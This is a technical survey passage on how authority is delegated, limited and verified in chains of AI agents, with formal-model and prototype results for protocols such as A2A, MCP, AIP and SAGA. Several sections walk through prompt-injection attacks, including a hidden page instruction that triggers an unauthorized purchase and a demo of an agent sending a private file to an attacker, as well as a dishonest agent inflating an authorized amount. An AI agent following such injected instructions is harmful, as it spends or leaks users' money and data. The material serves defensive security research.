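A signed chain also reveals more than a macaroon needs to. The merchant can read in D₁ that Ana would have paid 120 euros, which AP2 is designed to hide from the merchant.

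### Four recent designs

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, which are already used for web logins, with a credential that identifies the user, the agent and the agent's permissions. A service should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a particular person and that this person allowed the action.

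The credential can also describe what the agent cannot do. In one example, a doctor's agent logs in to a patient portal with the doctor's own account. The agent cannot process video, so it misses a specialist's recorded assessment, and the doctor overlooks the agent's standard warning that it did not use all the information. If the agent had presented a credential stating this limit, the portal could have asked a person to review the recording.

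The Human Delegation Provenance protocol, or HDP, is mainly a record of who passed a task to whom. Dalugoda (2026), in *HDP*, describes a token with a description of what the user authorized, signed by an issuer. For each delegation, a further entry goes on the end. If r is the issuer's first signature, the signature on entry n is

hₙ = Sign(sk, [r, entry 1, ..., entry n−1, new entry])

where the earlier entries include their own signatures. A receiver needs only the issuer's public key, the time and an identifier for the current session, so it can check the token without a network connection. However, a merchant at another company would have to learn the session identifier some other way.

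In version 0.1, the signing key, sk, always belongs to the issuer. Dalugoda acknowledges that a signature therefore shows that the issuer recorded an entry, not that the named agent produced it. If every agent has a copy of the key, any of them can invent entries, but if only the issuer has it, the issuer has to be online for every delegation, even though checking works offline. Dalugoda plans separate keys for each agent in version 0.2.

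The receiver can detect the removal of an entry from the middle of the chain, because the later signatures no longer match. But if a broker deletes the last entry, every remaining signature is still valid, so Dalugoda's claim that the receiver can detect a removal does not hold in that case. The chain in the previous section avoids this problem by naming the next agent's key.

Prakash's Agent Identity Protocol (AIP) enforces limits as well as recording them. (Other internet drafts use the same abbreviation, as Fane (2026) notes in *OpenA2A AIP*.) For chains of agents, it uses Biscuit, an open-source token format that uses public-key signatures and lets a holder add restrictions. The token's first block sets the permitted tools, a budget, an expiry time and the maximum number of delegations (three by default). Each agent that delegates adds a signed block with equal or narrower limits and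 a reason. In Prakash's example, a person allows searching and email with a budget of 500 cents, and the first agent delegates only searching, with a budget of 100 cents.

AIP adds too little delay to be an obstacle. In a test with two agents running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, it added about 2.4 milliseconds to a job that took 2.7 seconds. Prakash also tried six kinds of attack 100 times each, including forged tokens, expired tokens and attempts to use a tool outside the authorized scope. AIP rejected all 600 attempts, while ordinary signed tokens stopped four of the six kinds.

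The two they missed were exceeding the maximum number of delegations and leaving the reason blank. Ordinary tokens have no rules against either, so this part of the comparison is weak evidence about security, and an agent can satisfy the rule requiring a reason by writing "shopping". The tests also didn't cover a thief using a token before it expires, which Prakash says the token alone can't prevent.

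InterSAGE relies on a central registry, or a federation of several. Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *InterSAGE*, give each agent an identity card that the registry signs and that lists everything the agent may ever do. If a parent agent creates a child, the child's permissions must satisfy

S(child) ⊆ S(parent)

and its card can't outlast its parent's. But a child has to belong to the same organisation, so Ana's shopping agent could not create the broker this way. Agents from different organisations open a session instead, with the permissions

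S(session) = S(policy) ∩ S(A) ∩ S(B)

where A and B are the two agents and the policy is the receiver's own. The intersection prevents either agent from gaining permissions through the other. It also seems to rule out a common reason for hiring a specialist. If the broker can order from wholesalers and the shopping agent can't, then ordering from wholesalers isn't in the intersection. And both cards describe what the agents may do in general, not what Ana asked for today.

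Zou and colleagues argue that InterSAGE also limits the damage from a compromised operator better than AIP does, because the agent's developer sets an upper limit that the operator can't raise. That is plausible, but InterSAGE is a position paper that leaves formal proofs, performance measurements and attack tests to later work.

| Design | Who must be online | Who can verify | Does scope provably shrink? | How revocation spreads |
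|---|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth Token Exchange | The authorization server, at every exchange | Services that trust that server | No, the server decides | Not by default |
| Macaroons | The issuer, when someone uses the token | Only holders of the secret key | Yes, if the issuer checks every restriction | The issuer can reject an id, which stops every copy |
| South and colleagues | The login provider, when it issues credentials | The service or agent that receives the credential | No, services enforce the access rules | Through the OAuth system it extends |
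| HDP 0.1 | Nobody for checking; the issuer for each new entry, unless agents share its key | Anyone with the issuer's public key and the session identifier | No, it only records the scope | It doesn't; tokens expire, after 24 hours by default |
| AIP | Nobody, once the receiver has the necessary public keys | Anyone with those keys | Yes, for limits that software can compare | Mostly by expiry, in under an hour |
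| InterSAGE | The registry, for new cards and revocation checks | Anyone who trusts the registry's key | Yes by design, but untested | Revoking a parent's card invalidates all its descendants |

On paper, AIP fits Ana's purchase best, because the broker can receive a narrow part of her authority from another company's agent, and the merchant can check that authority without a shared secret. But AIP is still an early proposal. The IETF version, Prakash's *Agent Identity Protocol (AIP)* (2026), was an individual submission when revised on 19 August 2026, and the tests ran on a single machine.

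### Taking authority back

Suppose Ana finds a jacket in town and tells her shopping agent to stop. By then the broker has its own token, and a wholesaler may have another.

Under RFC 8693, an exchange is a one-time event that doesn't closely link the new token to the old one, so revoking Ana's original token doesn't automatically affect the broker's. A server may pass the revocation on, depending on how its owner built it. The server can also give the broker a refresh token, which lets it obtain further access after the original credential stops working. This is useful for long jobs, but the broker's authority can then outlast Ana's permission.

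Revocation can also stop more agents than intended. *Agent Identity Framework* (Sharif, 2026) points out that OAuth revokes access for a client, not for individual agents running under it. If the broker runs hundreds of agents as one client, the merchant may have to block them all to stop one.

Offline checking rules out immediate revocation, because a merchant that contacts nobody can't learn that Ana changed her mind a minute ago. HDP and AIP use offline checking and rely on expiry, and Dalugoda recommends lifetimes of minutes where security matters more. AIP also lets an agent publish a list of revoked keys, but Prakash's software doesn't check it. InterSAGE instead requires a merchant to query the registry or rely on a stored answer that may be out of date.

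Short token lifetimes work well for a purchase that takes a few minutes. If the broker has to watch the price for a week, a service must stay online to keep renewing its token. Ana can stop the broker by telling that service not to renew. This is a reasonable compromise for most purchases, though the merchant should probably ask for a fresh confirmation of an expensive one.

### Comparing amounts and comparing tasks

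Attenuation requires a way to decide whether one scope fits inside another. Scope B fits inside scope A if A permits everything that B permits. A computer can check this for amounts, dates and lists by confirming, for example, that 115 is at most 120, that Tuesday is before Friday, or that the one shop on B's list is among the three on A's.

Even for a spending limit, the companies have to agree on the currency and on whether the limit includes delivery. A limit on each purchase also doesn't limit the total, as with AP2's open mandates. The shopping agent could give two brokers a limit of 120 euros each, and both chains would pass every check. In AIP, the budget is a maximum for each token, not a running balance, and Prakash leaves the total to the software that runs the agents.

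Tasks described in words are much harder to check. Ana might ask for "something warm for the mountains", which the shopping agent passes on as "hiking clothes for a weekend trip". The second request might include a sun hat, which isn't warm, and leave out a warm sleeping bag. Software can't check whether the second request fits inside the first, because nobody has defined the full set of purchases that either phrase permits.

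HDP stores the user's intent as free text and leaves it to the application to judge whether an action fits. AGNTCY notes a similar limit for A2A tasks, where no service further down the chain can check a request against the original objective. AGNTCY's own policies use tool names instead, such as gmail_find_email. Software can compare these names exactly, but the names can be as coarse as OAuth scopes.

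InterSAGE uses a fixed vocabulary of permissions, such as fs.read for reading files, to determine what an agent may do. Open labels such as "legal-review" help others find the agent but grant it no permissions. This separation prevents a vague label from becoming a permission, but something still has to translate what Ana wants into the fixed vocabulary.

South and colleagues propose translating permissions in ordinary language into precise access rules that people can inspect. Every agent in the chain can then compare scopes mechanically. But if the translation turns "something warm" into "any clothing under 120 euros", each later check will enforce the wrong rule.

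A language model could instead compare the two descriptions at each hop. It would probably handle the sun hat sensibly, but the broker writes one of the descriptions and could include a prompt injection in it.

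## What formal models of the protocols show

Security arguments about protocols are easy to get wrong. In 1978 Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published a short protocol in which two parties identify themselves by decrypting each other's random numbers. Gavin Lowe found only seventeen years later that a dishonest participant could defeat it.

In Ana's purchase, that participant would be the broker. The shopping agent begins an honest run by sending the broker its name and a random number, encrypted for the broker. The broker decrypts the message, re-encrypts it for the merchant's agent and sends it on. The merchant's agent replies with the shopping agent's number and one of its own, encrypted for the shopping agent, and the broker forwards the reply unread. The shopping agent assumes the second number came from the broker, so it decrypts the number and returns it encrypted for the broker.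 The broker passes the number to the merchant's agent, which concludes it is connected to the shopping agent.

Lowe's attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key protocol works without breaking any encryption. He fixed the protocol by adding the replying party's name to the second message, and in 1996 he showed that a computer could find the attack.

### What a proof covers

To check a protocol by computer, an analyst models each party's steps and an attacker, then states a property that should always hold. The usual attacker, named after Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao, controls the whole network. It can read, delete, change and replay any message and build new ones from whatever it has learned, but it can't decrypt or sign without the key. As *The Secrets Must Not Flow* (2025) notes, this attacker also can't exploit weak algorithms or clues such as the time a computation takes.

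ProVerif and Tamarin, the two main tools, check such models for any number of simultaneous runs. They return a proof or a *trace*, the list of steps in an attack, but sometimes they never finish. TLA+ is a more general language for describing systems that change step by step. Its checker, TLC, tries every sequence of steps in a small version of the system. A trace from TLC shows a real failure of the model, but if TLC finds none, a larger version could still fail.

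Tudorache, Kurtev and van den Brand (2026) collect the standard properties in *Bridging Theory and Practice*. Their definitions of authentication use two events, which for the broker B and the merchant M are:

start(B, M, t): the broker starts a run with the merchant about the data t

end(M, B, t): the merchant finishes a run about t, apparently with the broker

| Property | What must hold | What can still go wrong |
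|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | The attacker never learns a secret value, such as Ana's address | Someone changes the price |
| Aliveness | If end(M, B, t) happens, the broker has run the protocol at some time, with anyone | The broker was ordering from a different shop |
| Weak agreement | If end(M, B, t) happens, so does start(B, M, t′), where t′ may differ from t | The broker ordered at 115 euros and the merchant's agent received 180 |
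| Non-injective agreement | If end(M, B, t) happens, so does start(B, M, t), with the same t | A thief replays the order and Ana gets two jackets |
| Injective agreement | In addition, start comes first and no other end event has the same t | A prompt injection makes the shopping agent order the watch |

Needham and Schroeder's protocol doesn't guarantee weak agreement, because the merchant's agent can finish a run apparently with the shopping agent when the shopping agent was active but never started a run with the merchant. For injective agreement, the data the two agents agree on, t, has to include something unique, such as an order number. Otherwise, two genuine orders for the same jacket would count as an attack.

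The watch order satisfies all four kinds of authentication, because the broker really did send it, once, to this merchant. To exclude it, the model needs an event for Ana:

end(M, B, t) ⇒ approve(Ana, t)

ProVerif and Tamarin can check a condition like this, but it is hard to model the approval, including whether the text on Ana's screen matches the text her device signs. Researchers seldom attempt anything similar. In 53 studies published between January 2022 and April 2025, Tudorache and colleagues counted authentication properties 38 times and accountability properties, which concern who is responsible after something goes wrong, only 7 times. They left "verification of intent" out of their classification because they considered it protocol-specific.

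### From a specification to a failing test

*Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition*, by Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, is the broadest formal study of agent protocols. It uses a system called AgentThread and covers MCP, A2A, ANP, the Agent Communication Protocol (ACP, now archived) and the Agent Client Protocol, which connects code editors to coding agents.

AgentThread extracts the clauses that affect security from each specification, 37 from MCP and 17 from A2A. It records whom each clause binds and whether it is a MUST, a SHOULD or a MAY, and notes where a rule is missing. A compiler turns these records into a TLA+ model that includes both readings of any clause that has two. TLC then searches for a sequence of at most 12 operations that violates a property, checking each property separately because it would otherwise stop at the first failure. Small adapter programs replay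 any sequence it finds against real software where they can.

In one very short MCP trace with no attacker, a client opens a session and closes it, but the credential from the session still works.

Of the 55 combinations of 11 properties and five protocols, 35 failed in TLC, 10 passed and 10 did not apply. Tests on real software confirmed 12 of the 35 failures. That may be an undercount, because a separate summary of the tests lists six confirmed failures for the Agent Client Protocol and two for ANP that the 12 don't include.

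A protocol can fail because an implementation breaks one of its rules or because it lacks a rule. MCP requires servers to sanitize tool outputs, but its software library broke this rule by passing on five test injections unchanged. The rule may be impossible to follow fully, since nobody has a reliable filter for prompt injection. A2A's four confirmed failures, in delegation, consent, audit records and credential revocation, all result from missing rules.

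A2A passed the check that an agent's stated capabilities are genuine, which seems generous given that signatures on Agent Cards are optional.

The study includes 80 software tests: 64 on the five protocols' libraries, 9 on combinations of protocols and 7 on MCP's reference servers. Some tests run an attack, and others only inspect the source code to confirm that a safeguard is missing. The software was safer than the model in one case, where MCP's session rules would have allowed an unsafe request but the HTTP layer underneath rejected it.

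### Authority that grows on the second hop

The A2A delegation trace depends on a property that Zheng and Zhang (2026) wrote out in *AgentRFC*, an earlier version of this work. For any two different agents a and b,

delegation[a][b] ⊆ original_caps[a]

so an agent may pass on only capabilities from its own original set. Applied to Ana's purchase, the trace looks like this:

1. The shopping agent may search and place orders. The broker may only search.
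2. The shopping agent delegates a search to the broker.
3. The broker, now under the attacker's control, delegates both searching and ordering to a wholesaler's agent.

TLC reports a failure because {search, order} is not a subset of {search}. A2A has no rule against the third step, so the model permits it.

In practice, the third step alone wouldn't let the wholesaler's agent order anything. A2A has no field that transfers permissions, and a careful merchant would ask for a credential that the broker can't supply. The danger comes when the merchant accepts the broker's claim without a credential, or when the broker's own account can place orders.

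The formula misses the second of these cases. If ordering is among the broker's own capabilities, the formula allows the broker to pass it on, even though Ana's agent asked only for a search. The formula may also be too strict. If original_caps lists only what an agent held at the start, as the name suggests, a broker that passes on exactly what it received will fail. For Ana, it would be better to compare what the broker passes on with what it received for this job, as attenuation does in a signed chain.

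### Untrusted text that crosses a bridge

A *bridge* is software that takes the output of one protocol and uses it in another. Ana's shopping agent is a bridge if it reads product pages through MCP and sends orders over A2A. For this combination, TLC found a trace that would run as follows in Ana's purchase:

1. An MCP tool returns a product page with a hidden instruction to buy the watch.
2. The shopping agent's software adds the page to the language model's context. From this point the formal model treats the bridge as compromised.
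3. The bridge sends the broker an A2A task with more authority than Ana's original request allowed.
4. MCP's records show a page and A2A's records show a task, but neither shows that the page caused the task.

Checking MCP alone shows that nothing filters the page, and checking A2A alone shows that nothing limits the delegation. Only the combined model shows that a stranger's text can result in permission to spend Ana's money.

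Zheng and colleagues built eight models, each combining two protocols or two systems that use the same protocol, and checked 43 security properties. The model checker TLC found counterexamples to 30 of them.

| Combination | Properties | Failed | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP and A2A | 9 | 7 | Untrusted text increases an agent's authority |
| MCP and MCP | 7 | 5 | An injection passes through one server to reach the client of another |
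| MCP and ACP | 4 | 3 | An operation avoids a consent check by switching protocols |
| A2A and ACP | 5 | 3 | The two protocols define authority differently |
| A2A and A2A | 4 | 2 | Authority grows between two groups of agents |
| MCP and Agent Client Protocol | 6 | 4 | Untrusted text leads to a change in local files |
| ANP and MCP | 4 | 3 | A verified agent delivers malicious text |
| ANP and A2A | 4 | 3 | A verified agent passes on too much authority |

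The failure rate of 70% depends heavily on which properties the researchers chose. In *AgentRFC*, with five combined models, the rate was 20 out of 21. The later study added models, included 12 properties that check whether a bridge stays within its assigned powers, and counted tests of the models' internal consistency separately. Zheng and colleagues warn against reading their results as estimates of how common these failures are.

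They also tested only two of the eight combinations in software, the pair of MCP servers and MCP with the Agent Client Protocol, so the MCP and A2A trace exists only in the model. It shows that the two specifications together allow the failure, but a particular shopping agent might still prevent it. The danger is realistic, though, because the study started from a demonstration by the security group Snyk Labs. In it, an agent fetched a web page through one MCP server, followed a hidden instruction in the page to read a private file through a second server, and sent the contents to the attacker through the first.

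The two ANP combinations are informative because ANP has the strongest built-in identity checks of the five protocols. After the merchant's agent verifies the broker's DID and decrypts its message, the message can still contain a prompt injection, and the broker can still claim more authority than Ana gave it. Limiting the content requires evidence beyond a verified identity, such as the log records that *PCM* (2026) attaches to messages for ordinary code to check.

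### Who is responsible for the bridge

For four of the protocols, Zheng and colleagues also recorded who is supposed to provide each safeguard and whether the software enforces it. Apart from structural checks on message formats and sessions, they found that only ANP's identity check has a responsible party and is enforced by the software. In 18 of the 32 gaps, the specification names a responsible party but the software library lacks a way for that party to provide the safeguard. No protocol makes anyone responsible for security at the bridge.

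This makes such failures hard to report and fix. If a researcher shows that a product page can trigger the watch order, MCP's maintainers can reply that the tool returned the page correctly, and A2A's that the order was well formed.

The company that runs the bridge seems the natural one to take on this duty, because only it can see both sides. For example, the company behind the shopping agent could require Ana's approval for any purchase the agent makes after reading an unfamiliar page. The specifications could fairly easily assign the duty to that company. But the merchant couldn't check whether the company had complied, so the rule would help Ana more than it would help the merchant.

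### Limits of the models, and version 1.0

AgentThread assumes that the transport is secure, so its results are not evidence for or against TLS or sender-constrained tokens. Its models are also small. The A2A model has four agents, three capabilities and eight messages. The researchers argue that larger numbers would mostly add copies of the same situations, which is plausible for attacks this short. Still, the 10 passes are less certain than the 35 failures, because the search could have missed a longer attack.

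The A2A software tested, 0.3.25, predates version 1.0. The new version's pause for authorization and its advice on rotating and revoking credentials narrow the gaps in consent and credentials but do not close either.

Delegation is still unresolved. In August 2026, three months after version 1.0.1, AGNTCY wrote that neither A2A nor MCP specifies what happens when an agent needs authority it doesn't have. A new run of AgentThread would therefore probably find the same delegation trace, and would classify the credential failure as a failure to follow a recommendation instead of a missing rule.

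### Proofs with ProVerif and Tamarin

A2A and MCP both borrow their login methods from OAuth, which researchers have studied formally for a decade. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) cites analyses of OAuth 2.0 from 2016, OpenID Connect from 2017 and a stricter version for financial services from 2019. In the 2016 analysis, Daniel Fett, Ralf Küsters and Guido Schmitz found that an attacker could make a client confuse two login servers and send one server's secret code to the other. They proved the protocol secure with their fixes applied. Agents that use OAuth correctly benefit from this work, but it covers only the login, not what an agent does afterwards.

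*Confidence-Guided Protocol IR for LLM-Aided Security Protocol Modeling* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses Tamarin to study session hijacking in MCP itself. An MCP server can give each client a session ID to send with later requests. If the server treats the ID as proof of identity, anyone who steals the ID can send requests as Ana's shopping agent, or place a message in the queue that the shopping agent reads. Tamarin reproduced both attacks, which the researchers already knew from the description they started with, and refuted the property that every accepted request comes from an authorized sender. The trace shows that the server compares two IDs but never checks whether the sender may use the session.

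A language model drafted the formal models in this study, and people reviewed the drafts. GPT-5.5, the best of the four language models tested, wrote formal models that gave the expected verdicts for 14 of 18 well-known protocols. But a formal model can pass every check and still describe the wrong protocol, as Li and colleagues warn. In GPT-5.5's model of EDHOC, a key exchange for small devices, a single process wrote both parties' messages and then verified its own signature. Tamarin still gave the expected verdicts, even though no message crossed the network for an attacker to intercept. Hand-written models can also contain such mistakes, which is a good reason to replay traces on real software, as AgentThread does.

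*Cross-protocol Attack Surface Analysis in Multi-agent AI Systems* (Mahipal, 2026) examines translation between MCP, A2A and FIPA-ACL, an agent language from 2002 that has no cryptographic authentication. Of 87 verdicts from ProVerif, Tamarin and TLA+, 77 confirmed the property being checked and 10 found a violation. The main violation occurs when a gateway translates a request from MCP into FIPA-ACL and back. FIPA-ACL has no place for the request's OAuth credential, so the request returns without it.

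Mahipal concludes that no gateway engineering can restore the credential. That is true of a gateway that keeps no records, but one that does keep them could store the credential and reattach it on the way back. The receiver would then have to trust the gateway to match each credential to the right request. In a companion paper, *Protocol Translation Vulnerabilities in LLM Agent Communication Stacks* (2026), Mahipal reports 16 properties that all hold. Such totals are hard to compare, because an analyst can split one requirement into several properties or check only the easy ones.

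### Proofs about the user's approval

The closest thing to a proof about Ana's approval comes from Yu, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *SUDP*. In their protocol the agent never holds a reusable credential, and a separate program, the custodian, stores it in encrypted form. A payment would work like this:

1. The shopping agent proposes an operation o, such as "pay merchant.example 115 euros".
2. Ana reviews o. Her device signs a hash of o together with a fresh random value from the custodian, and supplies a key that unlocks the stored credential.
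3. The custodian checks the signature, makes the payment and returns only the result to the agent.

The attacker in this model controls both the network and the agent, so the proof covers a shopping agent compromised by prompt injection. Yu and colleagues prove six properties by reduction, showing that anyone who could break the protocol could also break the signatures or encryption it relies on. Four properties address the main dangers: every payment has the user's authorization, the payment matches that authorization, it stays within the limits, and a compromised agent doesn't expose the credential. The other two cover theft of the custodian's stored data and of old credentials. A seventh, protection against an attacker who reads the custodian's memory during a payment, requires special hardware.

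The proof doesn't cover a hacked phone, or a user who approves the watch without reading the screen. When authority passes along a chain, the "authorizer" may be another agent, and the proof then shows only that that agent approved. Each grant covers a single operation, so the protocol suits a purchase that Ana confirms on the spot better than a week-long wait for the price to drop.

AP2 allows that kind of waiting, but no ProVerif or Tamarin model of it seems to have appeared. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) examines AP2 with a threat model and demonstrations of attacks. Judging by the definitions above, a proof of injective agreement looks feasible when Ana approves a final basket and the merchant accepts each basket only once, because the merchant's acceptance should match one signature over that basket. With an open mandate, Tamarin would probably find the order for two jackets quickly, and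 a proof would also have to assume that the credential provider refuses the second payment.

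## Experiments with tampering, replay and impersonation

A formal model can show that a protocol's rules permit an attack. An experiment on working software can also show which check stops an attack and how long the checks take. Researchers have built and attacked two prototypes relevant to Ana's purchase. One adds evidence of authority to a chain of A2A requests, and the other, SAGA, controls which agents may contact each other.

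### A reimbursement claim with four agents

Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems*, simulated a patient claiming back the cost of a treatment. A Reimbursement Client starts the claim. A Patient Agent authorizes a specific treatment, beneficiary and maximum amount, a Hospital Agent validates the claim, and an Insurance Agent decides on it. The Insurance Agent is in the same position as Ana's merchant, because it receives messages only from the Hospital Agent but needs to establish what the Patient Agent authorized.

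The researchers ran this claim in four configurations, C0 to C3, each of which adds one mechanism to the one before.

**C0** is plain A2A.

**C1** adds a signed description of the direct caller, using an A2A extension called Secure Passport. *Extensions in A2A* explains that anyone can define an extension, which agents list in their Agent Cards and clients activate with a header. The documentation uses Secure Passport as an example of how an extension can help agents personalise their answers, such as by passing on a user's preferred currency. The passport's signature is optional, and early sample code treated a passport as verified if the signature field wasn't empty. Donno and colleagues made the signature compulsory and checked it with the caller's public key.

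**C2** adds authorization evidence that travels along the whole chain. Let A be the authorization. The Patient Agent creates

E = [origin, hash of the origin's context, SHA-256(A), delegation path, issue time, expiry, nonce n₁, version]

t = MAC(k, E)

and the Hospital Agent adds its own step to the path before it forwards the evidence. Every agent that creates or checks evidence has the same key k. (The paper doesn't name its hash function; SHA-256 stands in for it here.)

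**C3** adds a fresh signature for each hop:

s = Sign(caller's private key, [sender, receiver, message ID, time, nonce n₂, hash of the text, hash of the protected metadata])

The protected metadata includes the passport, the authorization and the evidence. An attacker could still change any other metadata without invalidating the signature.

The receiver completes these checks before its application acts on the claim. It also checks that the signer of the request is the caller named in the passport, that the path ends at the receiver, and that the authorization matches its hash in E. Without these comparisons, an attacker could assemble a false claim from genuine parts of different claims.

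### Fourteen attacks fail and one succeeds

The researchers then tried 15 attacks, five of which changed one field of the authorization each.

| Attack | Layer that stops it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pretend to be another sender | C3 | The signature doesn't match the claimed sender's key |
| Change the text of the request | C3 | The hash of the text is different |
| Change the caller's passport | C3 | The hash of the metadata is different |
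| Change the authorization evidence | C3 | The hash of the metadata is different |
| Send the same request again | C3 | The receiver has already recorded n₂ |
| Change the amount, beneficiary, coverage, treatment or permitted action (five attacks) | C2 | The authorization no longer matches its hash in E |
| Add an unauthorized agent to the path | C2 | The receiver expects different agents |
| Send the claim to a different destination | C2 | The path doesn't end at the Insurance Agent |
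| Use an old authorization again | C2 | The Insurance Agent has already recorded n₁ |
| Use expired evidence | C2 | The expiry time has passed |
| Widen the scope passed to the Hospital Agent | None | No check compares the scopes |

C1 doesn't decide the outcome for any of them. The C3 signature also covers the passport, so the software rejects an altered passport before checking the passport's own signature. The experiment is therefore weak evidence for adding Secure Passport to a system that already signs every request.

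The software accepted all 400 honest claims, 100 in each configuration. The researchers also ran five attacks 100 times each, and the software rejected every attempt. These repetitions show that the software behaves consistently, but as Donno and colleagues point out, they don't measure how often it would catch other attacks.

In the successful attack, the researchers added the permission approve_reimbursement to the scope that the Patient Agent had passed to the Hospital Agent. The path check covers which agents took part, their order, and where the path ends. It doesn't test for attenuation, because it doesn't compare the scope at one hop with the scope at the next.

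The researchers ran this check separately from the rest of the system. In a complete claim, an outsider who widened the scope would also invalidate the MAC, so only someone with the key k could exploit the gap. The missing comparison would be easy to add here because the permissions are fixed labels.

### Separate records for requests and authorizations

An authorization has to last for the whole chain, although each request that carries it is valid for only one hop. When the Hospital Agent receives a request, it sends the Insurance Agent a new one with a different nonce, but the authorization inside keeps the nonce n₁.

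If the Insurance Agent recorded only request nonces, the Hospital Agent could reuse an authorization in a newly signed request. The new request would have a new nonce, so the insurer might pay twice. In Ana's purchase, a broker could similarly reuse her approval to order a second jacket.

If all the agents instead shared one record of authorizations and marked each authorization as used on arrival, the Hospital Agent would use up the authorization at the first hop, and the Insurance Agent would reject a legitimate claim.

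The prototype avoids both problems with two kinds of record. Each receiving agent records the nonces of the requests it accepts, and only the Insurance Agent marks an authorization as used, after the claim has passed its checks. If agents made these records before checking messages, an attacker could copy a nonce into an invalid message and cause the receiver to reject the genuine one.

But the program keeps both records only in memory, so a restart erases them, and an attacker could then reuse any authorization that hasn't expired. Donno and colleagues also didn't test what happens when two copies arrive at the same moment or reach different servers. An insurer with several servers would need a shared record.

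### How 120 euros became 9,000

In a separate experiment, the Hospital Agent itself was dishonest. It had its own private key for signing requests and, like the other agents that handle evidence, the shared key k. It went through four steps:

1. It received an authorization for at most 120 euros.
2. It changed the limit to 9,000 euros and computed the new hash, SHA-256(A′).
3. It put the new hash into the evidence, added its own step to the path and computed t′ = MAC(k, E′).
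4. It made a new passport and signed a new request with its own private key.

The Insurance Agent accepted the claim. The request's signature was valid because the Hospital Agent had sent it. The altered authorization matched its hash, the path contained the expected agents, and the MAC was correct. The Patient Agent had signed its own context, but the Hospital Agent could leave that context unchanged and alter only the amount.

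The shared key caused this result. Like any MAC, t′ shows only that some holder of k computed it, not that the Patient Agent did, so the result was predictable without an experiment. The test is still useful because it shows that none of the surrounding checks made up for this weakness, even though the full configuration signs every request.

A signature by the origin would stop this attack. The Patient Agent would compute

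s₀ = Sign(Patient Agent's private key, [SHA-256(A), Hospital Agent, Insurance Agent, expiry, n₁])

and the Hospital Agent would forward s₀ with the claim. Changing the limit to 9,000 euros would then invalidate s₀. The Insurance Agent would have to insist on the Patient Agent's signature, since otherwise the Hospital Agent could sign the altered authorization itself. All four participants already have signing keys in the prototype, so this repair looks cheap. Donno and colleagues also suggest macaroons or a signed statement at each hop.

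Even then, the origin is a program, and the prototype records the patient's own approval only as a symbolic entry in the path, without a signature. A manipulated Patient Agent could enter 9,000 euros before signing, and the insurer would receive a valid claim. To rule this out, the patient would have to sign the limit on a separate screen, as Ana does with an AP2 mandate.

### What the layers cost

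| Configuration | Median processing time | Added time | Message size | Added size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C0, plain A2A | 0.02 ms | | 513 bytes | |
| C1, signed caller context | 1.09 ms | 1.07 ms | 996 bytes | 483 bytes |
| C2, authorization evidence | 3.00 ms | 1.91 ms | 2,893 bytes | 1,897 bytes |
| C3, signature on each request | 5.11 ms | 2.12 ms | 3,870 bytes | 977 bytes |

With all the layers, the message is 3.87 kilobytes, which is still small but about seven and a half times as large as in plain A2A. The authorization evidence makes up almost half of the message. Processing times vary more than message size, and one run in twenty takes over 13.2 milliseconds.

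The timing covers only the security work on one computer. It leaves out the network, TLS, finding the other agents, permanent storage and communication between separate programs. A shared replay record would need some of these, and a single query to a database on another server could take as long as all the cryptography.

The experiment also used a fixed chain of four known participants, with invented medical data and keys that the researchers had installed in advance. It therefore provides little information about how overhead grows with longer chains, or how an insurer would get the key of a hospital it had never dealt with. The design has no way to replace or revoke a key.

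### How SAGA controls contact between agents

Syros, Suri and colleagues (2025) designed *SAGA* to handle registration and contact for agents on people's own devices, such as two calendar agents that arrange a meeting. They presented it at the NDSS security conference in 2026. A central service called the Provider keeps a register of users and their agents.

Applied to the broker and the merchant, it would work as follows:

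1. The merchant's owner registers with the Provider, and an outside identity service confirms that the owner is a real person.
2. The owner creates keys for the merchant's agent, signs its address and public keys, and uploads a supply of signed one-time public keys. The owner also sets a *contact policy*, which lists who may contact the agent.
3. The broker, which has registered too, asks the Provider for access. If the policy allows it, the Provider returns the agent's address and a single one-time key.
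4. The broker connects to the merchant's agent with mutual TLS and presents the one-time key. Both agents compute a shared secret, and the merchant's agent uses it to encrypt a token for the broker.
5. The broker attaches the token to each request. When the token expires or runs out of requests, the broker has to go back to the Provider for another one-time key.

The shared secret comes from a Diffie-Hellman exchange, in which each side combines its own private key with the other's public key and gets the same result:

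K = KDF(DH(merchant's one-time private key, broker's public key))

K = KDF(DH(broker's private key, merchant's one-time public key))

A KDF turns the result into an encryption key. The token contains a nonce, the issue and expiry times, the maximum number of requests and the broker's public key. This makes the token sender-constrained.

Each rule in a contact policy combines a pattern with a number of one-time keys. In one example, agents at company.com get 25 keys, but its calendar agents get only 10, because the most specific rule applies. A value of −1 blocks an agent. If a rule allows b keys and each token allows Q requests, the other agent can make at most

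b × Q

requests before the owner has to renew its allowance. With 10 keys and 10 requests per token, that is 100 requests.

### The attacks on SAGA and its costs

Syros and colleagues tested eight attacks. SAGA blocked a malicious agent that

- had no valid TLS certificate,
- had neither a one-time key nor a token,
- presented an expired or used-up token,
- used another agent's registration signature,
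- used a token issued to another agent,
- asked to contact an agent whose policy didn't allow it, or
- tried to register copies of itself, which the identity check on users prevents.

In the remaining attack, the malicious agent gained access with a valid token and could misbehave until the token expired or the victim agent's owner blocked it. Syros, Suri and colleagues (2026) count all eight attacks as successfully mitigated in their conference slides for *SAGA*, but that is generous in this case. A request limit helps against an agent that extracts data gradually, but it doesn't stop a fraudulent order for a watch, which takes only one request.

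The slides also report formal models in ProVerif and Verifpal, a similar tool. The models prove that registration and communication are authenticated and that communication stays secret. Syros and colleagues state that they do not aim to defend against prompt injection.

Issuing a token takes about 7 milliseconds of cryptography plus a trip to the Provider, and checking it on later requests takes about half a millisecond. For m requests, the cost of obtaining tokens is

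(round trip to the Provider + 7 ms) × m/Q, with m/Q rounded up

so a larger Q saves time but gives a compromised agent more freedom. The researchers calculated this cost for two agents in Asia and Europe, with a Provider in the western United States and Q set to 10. It came to 0.165 seconds per task. The shortest task, an expense report, took about 28 seconds, nearly all of it spent waiting for the language model, so SAGA added less than 0.6%. The 5 milliseconds in the reimbursement prototype would matter even less in such a task.

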